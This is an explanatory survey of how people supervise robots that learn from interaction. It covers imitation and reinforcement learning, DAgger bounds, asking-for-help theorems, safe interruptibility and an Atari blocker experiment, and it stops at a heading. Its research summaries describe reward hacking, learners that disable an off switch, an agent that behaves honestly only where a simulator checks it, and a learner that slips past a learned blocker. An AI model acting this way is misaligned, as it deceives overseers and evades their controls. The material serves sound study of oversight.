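# Human supervision of robots that learn from interaction

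## How a robot learns from interaction, and where people can step in

A robot learns from interaction when its control program changes because of what happened while the robot was acting. For example, a robot arm might drop a towel and later run a new version of its program built partly from the recording of that drop. An assembly-line arm that only repeats a programmed path does not learn in this way. People supervise this learning by steering or stopping the robot, choosing the recordings that go into training, deciding what counts as success, approving new versions of the program, and limiting where the robot may work.

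*Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, recounts several decades of research on robots that learn from people. In most of that work, a person showed the robot what to do, and the robot trained afterwards, out of the person's sight. Supervision becomes harder when the robot produces much of its own training data.

### A robot that folds towels

Towel folding is a common test task because cloth wrinkles, folds over its own corners and rarely lies the same way twice. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) used six towels and counted any attempt longer than two minutes as a failure.

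Picture two arms at a table, each with a gripper, one camera between them and another on each wrist. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, used this arrangement to fold eleven types of laundry, towels among them. The robot's policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as

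π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ] and Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H₋₁].

The observation oₜ consists of the camera images Iₜ, the written instruction ℓₜ (such as "fold the towel") and the positions qₜ of the robot's joints and grippers. Aₜ is a short sequence of H future movements. Given an observation, the policy assigns probabilities to possible sequences, and the robot carries out one of them. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy of this kind. Developers build one by further training a model, already pretrained on images and text from the web, to output robot movements.

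Robots usually start learning from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the common method, in which a person folds a towel by working controls linked to the robot's arms. The recording pairs the camera and joint readings at each moment with the movement that came next. In training, called imitation learning, the policy predicts that movement, and the training program adjusts the policy's parameters to bring the prediction closer to what the person did. Every hour of data requires a robot and an operator, the operator often cannot feel the cloth, and, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be useful.

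In reinforcement learning, a robot learns from attempts at a task, such as folding a towel. Each recorded attempt, from start to end, is a rollout. A numerical reward scores the rollout, and training makes the movements that led to higher scores more likely. Amin and colleagues use a simple reward that subtracts 1 point for every time step before the last. The last step subtracts nothing if the attempt succeeded and a large constant, C_fail, if it failed. A towel folded in 1,000 steps therefore scores about −1,000, one folded in 2,000 steps scores about −2,000, and a failure scores far lower than either. The formula contains nothing specific to towels, and a person supplies the task-specific judgment by labelling each rollout a success or a failure.

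Other developers include more of their own standards in the score. In *ALOE* (2026), a robot that folds T-shirts also receives the failure penalty if it closes its gripper on nothing, picks up several layers at once, shakes the shirt repeatedly or starts folding before the shirt is flat.

### The loop, step by step

Learning from interaction is a cycle of acting, recording, selecting data, training and loading the result back onto the robot.

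Before the robot moves, a person chooses where it will work. The choice may be broad, such as between a laboratory and a home, or as narrow as a single container. In *ALOE*, the garments start in a box measuring 35 by 24 centimetres, and a person resets the scene after each attempt. Baraka and colleagues count the choice of starting state as a teaching signal in its own right because it determines which parts of the task the robot practises.

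While the robot acts, a supervisor can veto a movement before the arms carry it out, or take over, steer the arms through the difficult part and hand control back. The supervisor's actions during a takeover are called a correction. Amin and colleagues let the robot make some attempts alone and had an expert operator supervise others. They note that an intervention disrupts the attempt, that even experts' corrections vary in quality, and that corrections do little for subtle matters such as overall speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to get the robot past points where it would otherwise stay stuck.

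The system then records images, joint positions and commands, along with who was in control and how the attempt ended. Someone has to decide how to use these records. In *ClothDojo* (2026), a simulation study of garment folding, the policy first makes 800 unassisted attempts at each task. A person looks for attempts in which the robot repeats the same motion or leaves the cloth in a much worse state, picks a moment to step in, restores the simulation to that moment and finishes the job in virtual reality. Real cloth can't be restored to an earlier state this way. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a folding model for household robots, was instead trained on a mix of demonstrations and corrections gathered from failures on real robots.

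Amin and colleagues discard very little data. A second learned program, the value function, estimates at each moment how many steps remain until success. They use these estimates to label each action "positive" or "negative", depending on whether it is better or worse than a threshold. This lets them train on failed attempts too, as negative examples. They label every human correction positive without using the estimate, because they assume that experts always correct well. If an expert corrects clumsily, the correction is still labelled as good behaviour.

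Training produces a checkpoint, a saved version of the policy. People control the training objective, the mix of old and new data, and the starting point. Amin and colleagues restart from the original pretrained checkpoint each round because they found this helps avoid drift. A person can then test the new checkpoint before it reaches the robot, and return to the old one if the results are poor. *HIL-UMI* (2026) gives each checkpoint ten trials per task. In a towel trial, the robot must flatten a randomly placed towel, fold it twice without wrinkles and put it in a basket.

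The loop thus offers people five points of control, and each has a limit.

| Point of control | What a supervisor can do with the towel robot | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Veto a movement, or take over when a gripper is about to miss a corner | Errors that nobody notices in time |
| Data | Keep, drop or mark recordings; add corrections | Situations the robot never got into |
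| Reward | Decide what counts as a folded towel | Anything the score leaves out |
| Update | Test a checkpoint, refuse it, restore an older one | Failures too rare to turn up in the test |
| Place | Keep the robot at one table with one basket | How it would behave in a stranger's kitchen |

### Why a small error grows

Demonstrations cover only some of the ways a towel can lie. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) deliberately began with three layouts (horizontal, vertical and slightly disordered) and widened the range later. Suppose a policy trained on those three layouts closes its left gripper a centimetre short of the corner, and the towel comes up skewed. No demonstration contains a towel in that position, because the person at the controls never missed the corner and so never had to recover. The policy still outputs a movement, probably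 a poor one, and the cloth bunches into a shape even further from anything in the data.

This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets is called distribution shift. Theorists have put bounds on how fast such errors can accumulate over a long task. The shift can also come from outside the policy. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) lists new objects, changing users, worn hardware and drifting sensors among its causes. Even a small shift can cause failure. Kadam and Parsa describe a simulation benchmark on which two well-known VLAs scored above 90%, then fell to 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions.

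Additional demonstrations can improve a policy less than letting robots act under it while people step in. In *SOP* (2026), a study of VLAs trained on a fleet of robots, 80 extra hours of demonstrations raised one policy's success rate from 0.576 to 0.612. Three hours of the robots acting under their own policy, with people stepping in, raised it from 0.571 to 0.800. The comparison somewhat favors the second method because the three hours are clock time, and the smaller experiments in that study ran up to four robots at once, so the robot-hours may be higher. The gap is still wide. A plausible explanation is that errors such as a skewed towel appear in the data only after the robot has made them.

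### What reinforcement learning changes for the supervisor

When a robot learns only from demonstrations, a person makes the dataset and can, in principle, watch all of it before training begins. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* that once the robot's own attempts enter the data, its behaviour determines which situations the data contain. They see this as an advantage for interactive teaching, since the teacher's feedback then applies to situations the robot actually encounters. Reinforcement learning depends even more on the robot's behaviour, because its attempts are the main source of data. If the current policy never reaches the second fold, there are no recordings of it, good or bad, for the reward to score.

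The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to train a simulated robot to hammer a nail. The robot failed to learn when it was rewarded only for finishing the job. When it also earned points for intermediate steps, it learned the task after 50 hours of training, but its grip was awkward. Starting with 25 human demonstrations reduced training to about six hours and produced better technique. Developers therefore often begin with imitation and move on to reinforcement learning once the policy succeeds some of the time.

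From then on, training can compound a supervisor's mistake. For example, a reward might check the towel only from the overhead camera. A policy that tucks the crumpled part underneath then scores well, so training makes tucking more common, and the next batch of rollouts consists largely of tucked towels. A person who inspects that batch for bad data will find attempts that look consistent and have high scores, because the fault is in the reward used to score them. This is reward hacking, and a supervisor who only corrects movements may not catch it.

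Amin and colleagues allow up to 500 seconds for an item in their varied laundry task, and the arms receive 50 commands a second, so one human label of success or failure can cover 25,000 commands. Any finer estimate of which movements helped comes from the value function, which no person checks command by command. Baraka and colleagues add that human evaluations of this kind are easy to give but often lack specific guidance, and that they vary between people and with a person's attention. Corrections give more guidance, provided the supervisor can identify the error.

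So the supervisor's job shifts from showing the robot what to do towards auditing how it learns. The supervisor has to check which situations the current policy reaches, whether the score still measures folding, and whether the rollouts shown on screen are representative.

### Frozen, batch and continuous updating

How often a robot's policy is updated makes a large difference to how the robot learns and where people can step in. Once a robot with a frozen policy leaves the laboratory, it may record what it does, but its behaviour on a given towel will not change unless somebody installs a new version. In batch updating, developers collect rollouts, retrain the policy and send the robot out again. Amin and colleagues work this way and report that a single round often brings a large improvement. The pause between batches gives people time to look through the data and test the checkpoint.

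Continuous updating mostly removes the pause. In *SOP*, each robot uploads its recording after each attempt while a central computer trains continuously, and new checkpoints reach the robots within seconds to tens of seconds. The robots switch checkpoints only at safe boundaries, such as between attempts, so that the policy does not change halfway through a fold and corrupt the recording. No person could run ten towel trials on every version at that pace, so approval has to take some other form, such as automatic tests or limits on how far a checkpoint may depart from the last one.

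Frozen policies are still the norm, as far as the 2026 literature shows. Nguyen and colleagues write that most humanoid systems train offline and stay static once deployed. Kadam and Parsa call supervised fine-tuning, or imitation on data from the target robot, the default way to adapt a VLA. Of the 22 main models they compare, seven make a distinctive choice at this stage, and only two of those seven use reinforcement learning. For the companies that *Understanding AI* covered, robots that gather training data while doing useful work were still mostly an ambition. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described a chicken-and-egg problem in which a robot must already be useful before its work can supply good data. These sources draw on published research and interviews, and none includes a count of robots in service, so company practice may have moved further than the papers.

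### Kinds of evidence

Claims about supervising such robots rest on different kinds of study. A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, but a tired person at a control panel may not meet them. Simulation allows thousands of attempts, including dangerous ones, at little cost, but its weak point is the physics. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in *Understanding AI*, leave cloth out of their simulated training and call it an open challenge. Kadam and Parsa cite a benchmark in which simulated scores closely tracked real ones, though for only two robot setups.

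Laboratory trials use real towels and can compare two methods under the same conditions, but they are usually small. If a robot succeeds in eight of ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. With forty successes in fifty trials, the interval narrows to between 66% and 90%. The measures can also leave out human work. *SOP* excludes the time people spent resetting the scene when it reports completed attempts per hour, which is reasonable for comparing policies but misleading for anyone who wants to know how much labour the robot saves.

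Field trials test the robot in conditions that nobody arranged, but they give up much of the control that makes a comparison fair. Fleet trials can show how learning and supervision change when a few people supervise many robots, which single-robot experiments cannot show. Experiments on supervisors measure how quickly and how well people notice trouble. An accident report proves that a given failure can happen, but not how often. Proposals and laws are evidence of what somebody recommends or requires, but only trials or records of use can show whether a rule keeps a robot from hurting anyone.

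## What can be proved about learning with a supervisor

When a robot lifts a towel crookedly, it can end up in a state that no demonstration covers. Theorists have calculated how much such errors can worsen performance over a whole task, and how much a supervisor can limit the damage. Their theorems cover corrections, irreversible mistakes, and how overrides affect what a robot learns. Real robots meet some of the theorems' assumptions better than others.

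### Correcting the states that the robot reaches

Suppose a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, so that a wholly failed attempt costs T. A policy π, trained only on demonstrations, chooses a wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a known bound on its expected total cost J(π), where π* is the expert's policy:

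J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

T is squared in the bound because the policy has T chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can spoil every step after it. For T = 100 and ε = 1%, the extra cost is at most 100² × 0.01 = 100. That is already the maximum total cost of any attempt, so the bound guarantees nothing for these values.

In a simple bad case, the policy has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, and a slip ruins that step and every later one. The expected number of ruined steps is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ over all the steps. This is about 11 for a task of 50 steps and about 37 for a task of 100, so doubling the length more than triples the number of ruined steps.

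Ross and his co-authors propose DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that collects the expert's advice in states the robot's own policy has reached.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, let the expert choose a fraction βᵢ of the actions and the current policy π̂ᵢ the rest. Usually β₁ = 1, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations. In the simplest version the expert never steers again after that.
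3. Record attempts of T steps each.
4. For every state s in the recordings, ask the expert for the action π*(s) that he or she would have taken there.
5. Add these pairs of state and action to D, and keep all the earlier pairs.
6. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D.
7. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best on validation data.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that in step 4 the expert has to decide whether the learner's action was right and, if not, what the learner should have done. In the towel example, a person would look at the skewed cloth and specify the movement that straightens it, which gives the next policy an example of recovery.

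How much this helps depends on how forgiving the task is. Ross and colleagues measure that with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight after it. If a missed corner costs five extra steps, u is 5. If the robot was carrying a glass and drops it, u is as large as the number of steps left. A policy that errs in a fraction ε of the states it reaches itself then satisfies

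J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

For T = 100 and ε = 1%, the extra cost is at most 1 when u = 1 and at most 5 when u = 5. When u = 100, the bound is back at 100, so the corrections give no improvement. The comparison with plain imitation also favors DAgger slightly, because ε now refers to the robot's own states, where 1% may be harder to reach than in the tidy states of the demonstrations.

The proof replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time. It compares an attempt in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the task with one in which the policy acts for t + 1 steps before the expert finishes. The second attempt has a higher cost only if the policy chooses wrongly at step t + 1, and the increase is at most u. After T such changes, the policy controls the whole attempt, and the increases add up to at most uTε. A second argument shows that DAgger finds a suitable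 policy. Each round's policy is the one that best fits all the data collected so far, and over many rounds the average error of these policies approaches that of the best single policy on the same data. At least one of them must therefore do well in the states it reaches.

Ross and his co-authors tested DAgger in two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a person labeled about 1,000 images per round with the correct steering. More demonstrations did not help the policy trained only by imitation, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy trained only by imitation often got stuck against obstacles, and DAgger's later rounds added this situation to the training data.

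These tests went better than the theory guarantees. The main theorem assumes unlimited attempts in every round and a strongly convex training loss, which deep networks generally do not have. With limited attempts, the number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows with u²T². For T = 100 and u = 1, that is 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, while the kart needed only 15. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also cautions that DAgger's bounds do not guarantee performance with finite data.

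### When demonstrations alone are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute how much of DAgger's advantage is fundamental. They study behaviour cloning (plain imitation) on ordinary demonstrations, using a common training loss, the logarithmic loss. At each step, this loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action.

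Here J stands for reward, so a good policy has a high J. With n demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy π̂ satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies that training could have produced and R is the highest total reward. The length of the task does not appear. Suppose a folded towel earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so that R = 1, and suppose there are a million candidate policies and δ is 5%. The right-hand side is then about 140/n. With 1,400 demonstrations the robot's success rate is within ten percentage points of the expert's, whether folding takes 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, which is the rate that earlier theory had promised only with a live expert.

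The proof counts bad attempts, meaning those in which the policy and the expert disagree at least once. Until the first disagreement they produce the same states, so the chance of a bad attempt is the same whichever of them controls the robot. Demonstrations are therefore enough to estimate this chance. A bad attempt loses at most R. The logarithmic loss suits this argument because its sum over a demonstration depends only on the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's whole sequence of actions.

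The T²ε arithmetic still holds. A policy that errs at 1% of steps disagrees with the expert at least once in 63% of attempts of 100 steps, and each disagreement may have serious consequences. Foster and his co-authors change the estimate of how many demonstrations it takes to reduce that 1% error rate.

The result requires that the class of candidate policies contains the expert's policy, that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, that training uses the logarithmic loss, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all robot policies do. The table shows how the number of recordings needed for a fixed total shortfall grows with T when each step can earn up to one point. The number μ has the same role as u.

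| Setting | Demonstrations alone | Expert labels on the robot's own states |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent expert, training that counts wrong actions | T² | μT |
| Consistent expert, logarithmic loss, shared parameters | T | μT |
| Consistent expert, logarithmic loss, separate parameters for each step | T² | μT |
| Expert who varies, logarithmic loss, shared parameters | T², or T if mistakes are recoverable | No general improvement |

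Foster and colleagues also prove that the second row leaves little room for improvement. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and easily recoverable mistakes in which every algorithm, with or without a live expert, falls short by an amount proportional to T/n.

In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow as the task got longer, as predicted. But the experts were trained policies, and a network can probably copy another network more easily than it can copy a person. When a person folding a towel sees things that the robot's cameras miss, no policy working from the images can reproduce what the person does, so the first condition fails. People also vary. Foster and his co-authors expect the benefits of corrections seen in practice to be real, and suspect that current theory is too coarse to explain them. *Learning Optimal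 and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recounts bounds from 2021 that also favour learners with access to a live expert or a simulator. The fleet study *SOP* found that supervised acting helped more than extra demonstrations, which would be surprising if robots met all four conditions.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

When the robot drops the glass, u is large and DAgger's bound is no better than the bound for plain imitation. Mistakes like this are a more pressing problem in reinforcement learning, because the learner tries actions to find out what they do. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the learner can get from any state to any other, which makes every mistake reversible.

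Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. In this literature, an agent is a learner together with whatever it controls. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually acts as well as possible from its current situation, in any environment that a computer could simulate. Cohen and his co-authors assume that no course of action earns nearly the highest reward forever, and prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated, where "incapacitated" means that it can no longer destroy itself.

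The proof depends on the agent having to keep trying every behaviour forever. Suppose it gave up on one after 100 tries. There is a conceivable environment, identical to the real one so far, in which the 101st try brings the highest reward forever. An agent that must do well in all environments can't ignore this one, so it tries again. If a behaviour carries a 1% risk of destruction each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500.

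An agent that must eventually find the best behaviour in every possible world has to take every risk. A towel-folding robot doesn't explore this way, because its developers end the training, but the theorem implies that a safe agent needs a more modest goal. Cohen and colleagues describe such an agent, called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it expects to learn enough from exploring, it hands control to a mentor and watches. In the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor does, and the chance that it hands over control goes to zero. The mentor may be mediocre at the task, but people must be able to trust the mentor not to cause a disaster.

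They also compare this arrangement with a mentor who vetoes dangerous actions. They consider the veto better if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because it disturbs the agent less. But people avoid many complicated and dangerous sequences of actions simply because they would never think of them, and they may not recognise such a sequence when a robot begins one.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines how often a mentor would have to be available to a learning agent. At each step, the agent meets a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what he or she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, but the agent never sees these probabilities. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is their product, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance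 of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

The agent also needs a basis for applying advice from one situation to another. Plaut and his co-authors assume local generalization: if the mentor's action in situation x′ is used in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some fixed L.

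Even so, their first theorem is negative. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps T, then in the worst case regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would have been safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section doesn't help with the others. With a million decisions, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections. About 900,000 decisions fall in those sections, and the agent gets about 450,000 of them wrong because it can only guess. Wrong decisions carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, but there are so many that the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

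The number of sections must be chosen carefully. With a million sections, local generalization would make the risk of each mistake so low that the agent would survive about 88% of the time. The proof works because the number of sections can lie between the number of questions and the number of decisions.

Their second theorem is positive and applies when the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Formally, the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and has finite Littlestone dimension or, if situations arrive with enough randomness, finite VC dimension. Both dimensions measure how freely a class can assign actions to situations. In the negative example, each section had its own arbitrary rule, so the dimension grew without limit.

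The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. Occasionally, at random, it queries the mentor and lowers the weights of the candidates that disagreed. Otherwise it picks a candidate according to the weights. It takes the action that candidate proposes if the mentor is on record as having taken it in a similar situation, and queries the mentor if not. Mistakes are rare because of the weights, and the similarity check limits the harm each one does. Total regret and the share of steps with a query both go to zero as T grows.

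Regret and the share of questions may go to zero very slowly. Let n be the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the share of questions like T^(−1/(4n+2)). After a million decisions, the bounds are 1% and 10% with n = 1, but 52% and 72% with n = 10. With n = 10, the bound on the share of questions would not fall to 10% until 10⁴² decisions. These are upper limits, so an agent may need much less help, and the theorem does not predict how soon supervision can end.

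The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor in the same sequence of situations, but a robot's actions determine which situations come next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to this case. In its example, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and can't tell which is which without help. Some definitions of success would count an agent that chose wrongly as doing fine afterwards, because every action then open to it is equally bad. The 2025 definition instead starts the agent and the mentor in the same place and compares their total rewards, with each facing the situations its own actions lead to.

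The proof covers four learning problems, each harder than the last. It starts with an algorithm that receives the right answer after every step and converts it into one that receives answers only when it asks. Having this algorithm also ask in unfamiliar situations makes it avoid catastrophe. The last stage needs no change to the algorithm, because Plaut and his co-authors show that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general must also collect nearly as much reward as the mentor. The average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks both go to zero, with no resets and an unlimited number of possible states. The earlier guarantees of this kind that they found assumed a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. The new bound also weakens as measurements are added. With n measurements, the average shortfall after T steps shrinks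 like T^(−1/(2n+2)), which after a million steps is about 3% for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10.

### What an override teaches the learner

So far the learner has treated the supervisor's action as advice to copy. A supervisor may also stop the robot or replace its action while reinforcement learning continues, and what the robot learns then depends on how the learning rule handles the interruption. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong described the problem in 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's notice *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) gives their example of an agent that loses reward whenever somebody presses a red button, and so learns to disable the button. They call an agent safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

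Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning rules, both estimate the value of an action as the reward it brings plus the value of what comes next, but they calculate the second part differently. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state, whether or not the robot took it. This makes it off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. Sarsa is on-policy because it uses the value of the action that actually followed.

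Suppose a robot can reach for a towel across the edge of a table, which leads to a state worth 10. On this route, the supervisor overrides the next action half the time with a retreat worth 0. Reaching from behind a box, where the supervisor can't see, leads to a state worth 6. Q-learning values the first route at 10 and keeps choosing it. Sarsa values it at 5, the average of 10 and 0, and so comes to prefer the hidden route. The reward has no term for the supervisor, so this preference comes entirely from the overrides.

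Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a small modification makes Sarsa so. The proof requires the agent to keep exploring. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that their definition ensures this by letting the probability of obeying an interruption rise towards 1 over time, but not letting interruptions take effect constantly from the start. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, likewise classed Q-learning as safe and two on-policy methods, unmodified Sarsa and policy gradient, as unsafe.

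Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that whether an algorithm is on-policy does not determine how it responds to overrides. They model any override as a function that takes the policy and the current state and returns the action carried out. They then compare two on-policy versions of Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa updates its value estimates using the next action that the policy would have chosen, and empirical Sarsa uses the next action that the robot carried out. Virtual Sarsa ends up with the same policy as Q-learning and ignores overrides, while empirical Sarsa takes future overrides into account. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, take all overrides into account.

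In one of their experiments, the supervisor relies on a simulator. The agent chooses between a simulated and a real version of a task, and in either one it can do the job honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while cheating earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent picks the real task, the supervisor first runs the agent's policy in simulation and, if the policy cheats there, aborts the real attempt with a penalty of 3. For each method, all 100 training runs ended the same way. The last column comes from a separate test in which a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch.

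| Learning rule | What the agent does | Reward | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Picks the real task, cheats in both versions, gets caught | −3 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | The same | −3 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Picks the simulated task, where nobody checks, and cheats | 1 | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Picks the real task, works honestly in simulation, cheats in reality | 3 | Yes |

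The agent in the last row deceives its supervisor without being told to, because that policy has the highest reward. Langlois and Everitt therefore prefer the agents that earn −3, because these keep getting caught and so show the supervisor that the reward is faulty.

Ignoring overrides has drawbacks. In another test, the agent can drink whisky, which gives a small reward but makes its later movements random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn to drink it because they ignore the random movements, as they do any other modification of their actions. A robot arm that learned this way would not avoid damaging its own motors. It also would not learn what the supervisor was trying to prevent. If the reward does not penalise falling off the table, the Q-learning robot in the example above will reach across the edge once it is unsupervised. Empirical Sarsa could also go wrong there, by learning that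 the edge is safe because somebody always steps in.

The guarantees for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa also assume that the states and actions fit in a finite table and that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who always blocks a dangerous action breaks the second assumption, because the learner never finds out what the action does. These proofs do not cover robots' policies, which are large networks, often trained on a mixture of rewards and imitated corrections.

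### How well real robots fit the assumptions

All the results on asking and correcting assume a competent mentor, though in different senses. DAgger needs someone who knows the right action even in states they would never have entered, which is harder than demonstrating. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that when control switches constantly between the policy and the expert, the system oscillates and the expert struggles to give useful corrections. Human-gated variants of DAgger reduce the switching by letting the expert decide when to take over and when to hand back control, but they depend on the expert noticing trouble in time.

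Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to be mediocre, but they measure the agent against that mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each decision, the chance of getting through 10,000 decisions is 37%, and an agent with zero regret does no better. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no reliably safe mentor exists. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy and never gets tired or changes their mind, which is optimistic for a person on a long shift.

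The theorems differ more sharply in how soon they need the supervisor's answer. DAgger's expert can label the recordings the next morning, but then nobody protects the robot during the attempt. In the experiment, the kart could fall off the track and start again. In the catastrophe models, the mentor answers before the agent acts. A robot arm that receives 50 commands a second leaves only 20 milliseconds for that answer, so in practice it would have to stop and wait. It can do that while handling a towel on a table, but a humanoid robot can't stop mid-stride.

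The supervisor also has to supply every label, and twenty rounds of DAgger at the kart's rate require about 20,000. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes labelling every state as effective but inefficient, and later methods request labels for only some states. ThriftyDAgger, as *Physical AI* describes it, requests help when several copies of the policy disagree or when the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. Such triggers reduce the supervisor's work, but a policy whose copies are all confidently wrong will not request help. Trials are needed to measure how much work supervision takes, because the theorems give only rates of growth.

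The assumption that similar states call for similar actions is the hardest to check. It is reasonable when a towel lies a centimetre to the left, but much less so when a gripper holds one layer of cloth or two, because the camera images may be almost identical even though the right movements differ. Plaut and his co-authors reply that the assumption need only hold for some description of the situation, which could include the number of layers, and that a program for detecting unfamiliar inputs could supply the measure of distance. The guarantee then depends on that program, because the robot will go ahead without asking if the program rates the two-layer grip as familiar.

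## Simulated trials in which a person blocks dangerous actions

Under the theorems on asking for help, a supervisor's work can shrink over time, but perhaps only after an impractical number of decisions. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried a shortcut in which a person blocked a learner's dangerous actions for a few hours, and a program trained on those decisions then took over. They used Atari video games, where catastrophes harm nobody and a computer can count them all.

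### Blocking by hand, then by program

Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the supervisor finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive can be allowed to go too slowly but not to hit a pedestrian. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't avoid catastrophic actions from the start, because it learns which actions are bad by trying them.

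1. A new learner starts to play, and the game runs slowly enough for a person to check every frame.
2. At each step, the person sees the state of the game and the action that the learner proposes. An acceptable action goes through.
3. If the action is catastrophic, the person sends a safe action to the game instead. The learner receives a penalty in place of the normal reward.
4. The computer stores every state and proposed action, labeled "blocked" or "allowed".
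5. After about four and a half hours, the researchers pause the game and train an image classifier, the blocker, to predict the person's labels. They test it on labeled examples that they kept out of its training.
6. Once the blocker does well on this test, the person leaves. The game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours, and the blocker stays on permanently.

A missed catastrophe is worse than a needless veto, so the researchers set the blocker to veto even actions it rated only slightly suspicious. If this stops the learner from making progress, they can gradually relax the setting.

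Two of the paper's authors acted as supervisors. They chose catastrophes that a last-moment change of action could prevent, so the supervisors needed no skill at the game.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | "Up" | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | The same movement without firing | No catastrophes |
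| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | Another choice by the learner | 1 death per 10,000 frames, against 50 with no oversight |

Learners without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker also prevented every catastrophe by learners that were not used to train it, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

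Road Runner was harder because dying can raise the score. A player that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where a beginner scores more than on the second. An early version of the blocker kept deaths rare for most of the training. After 16 million frames, the learner began running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker allowed this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The learner tried actions partly at random, and the reward reinforced the ones that the blocker allowed, so it evaded the blocker without planning to. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to the figure in the table.

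### Why a penalty was not enough

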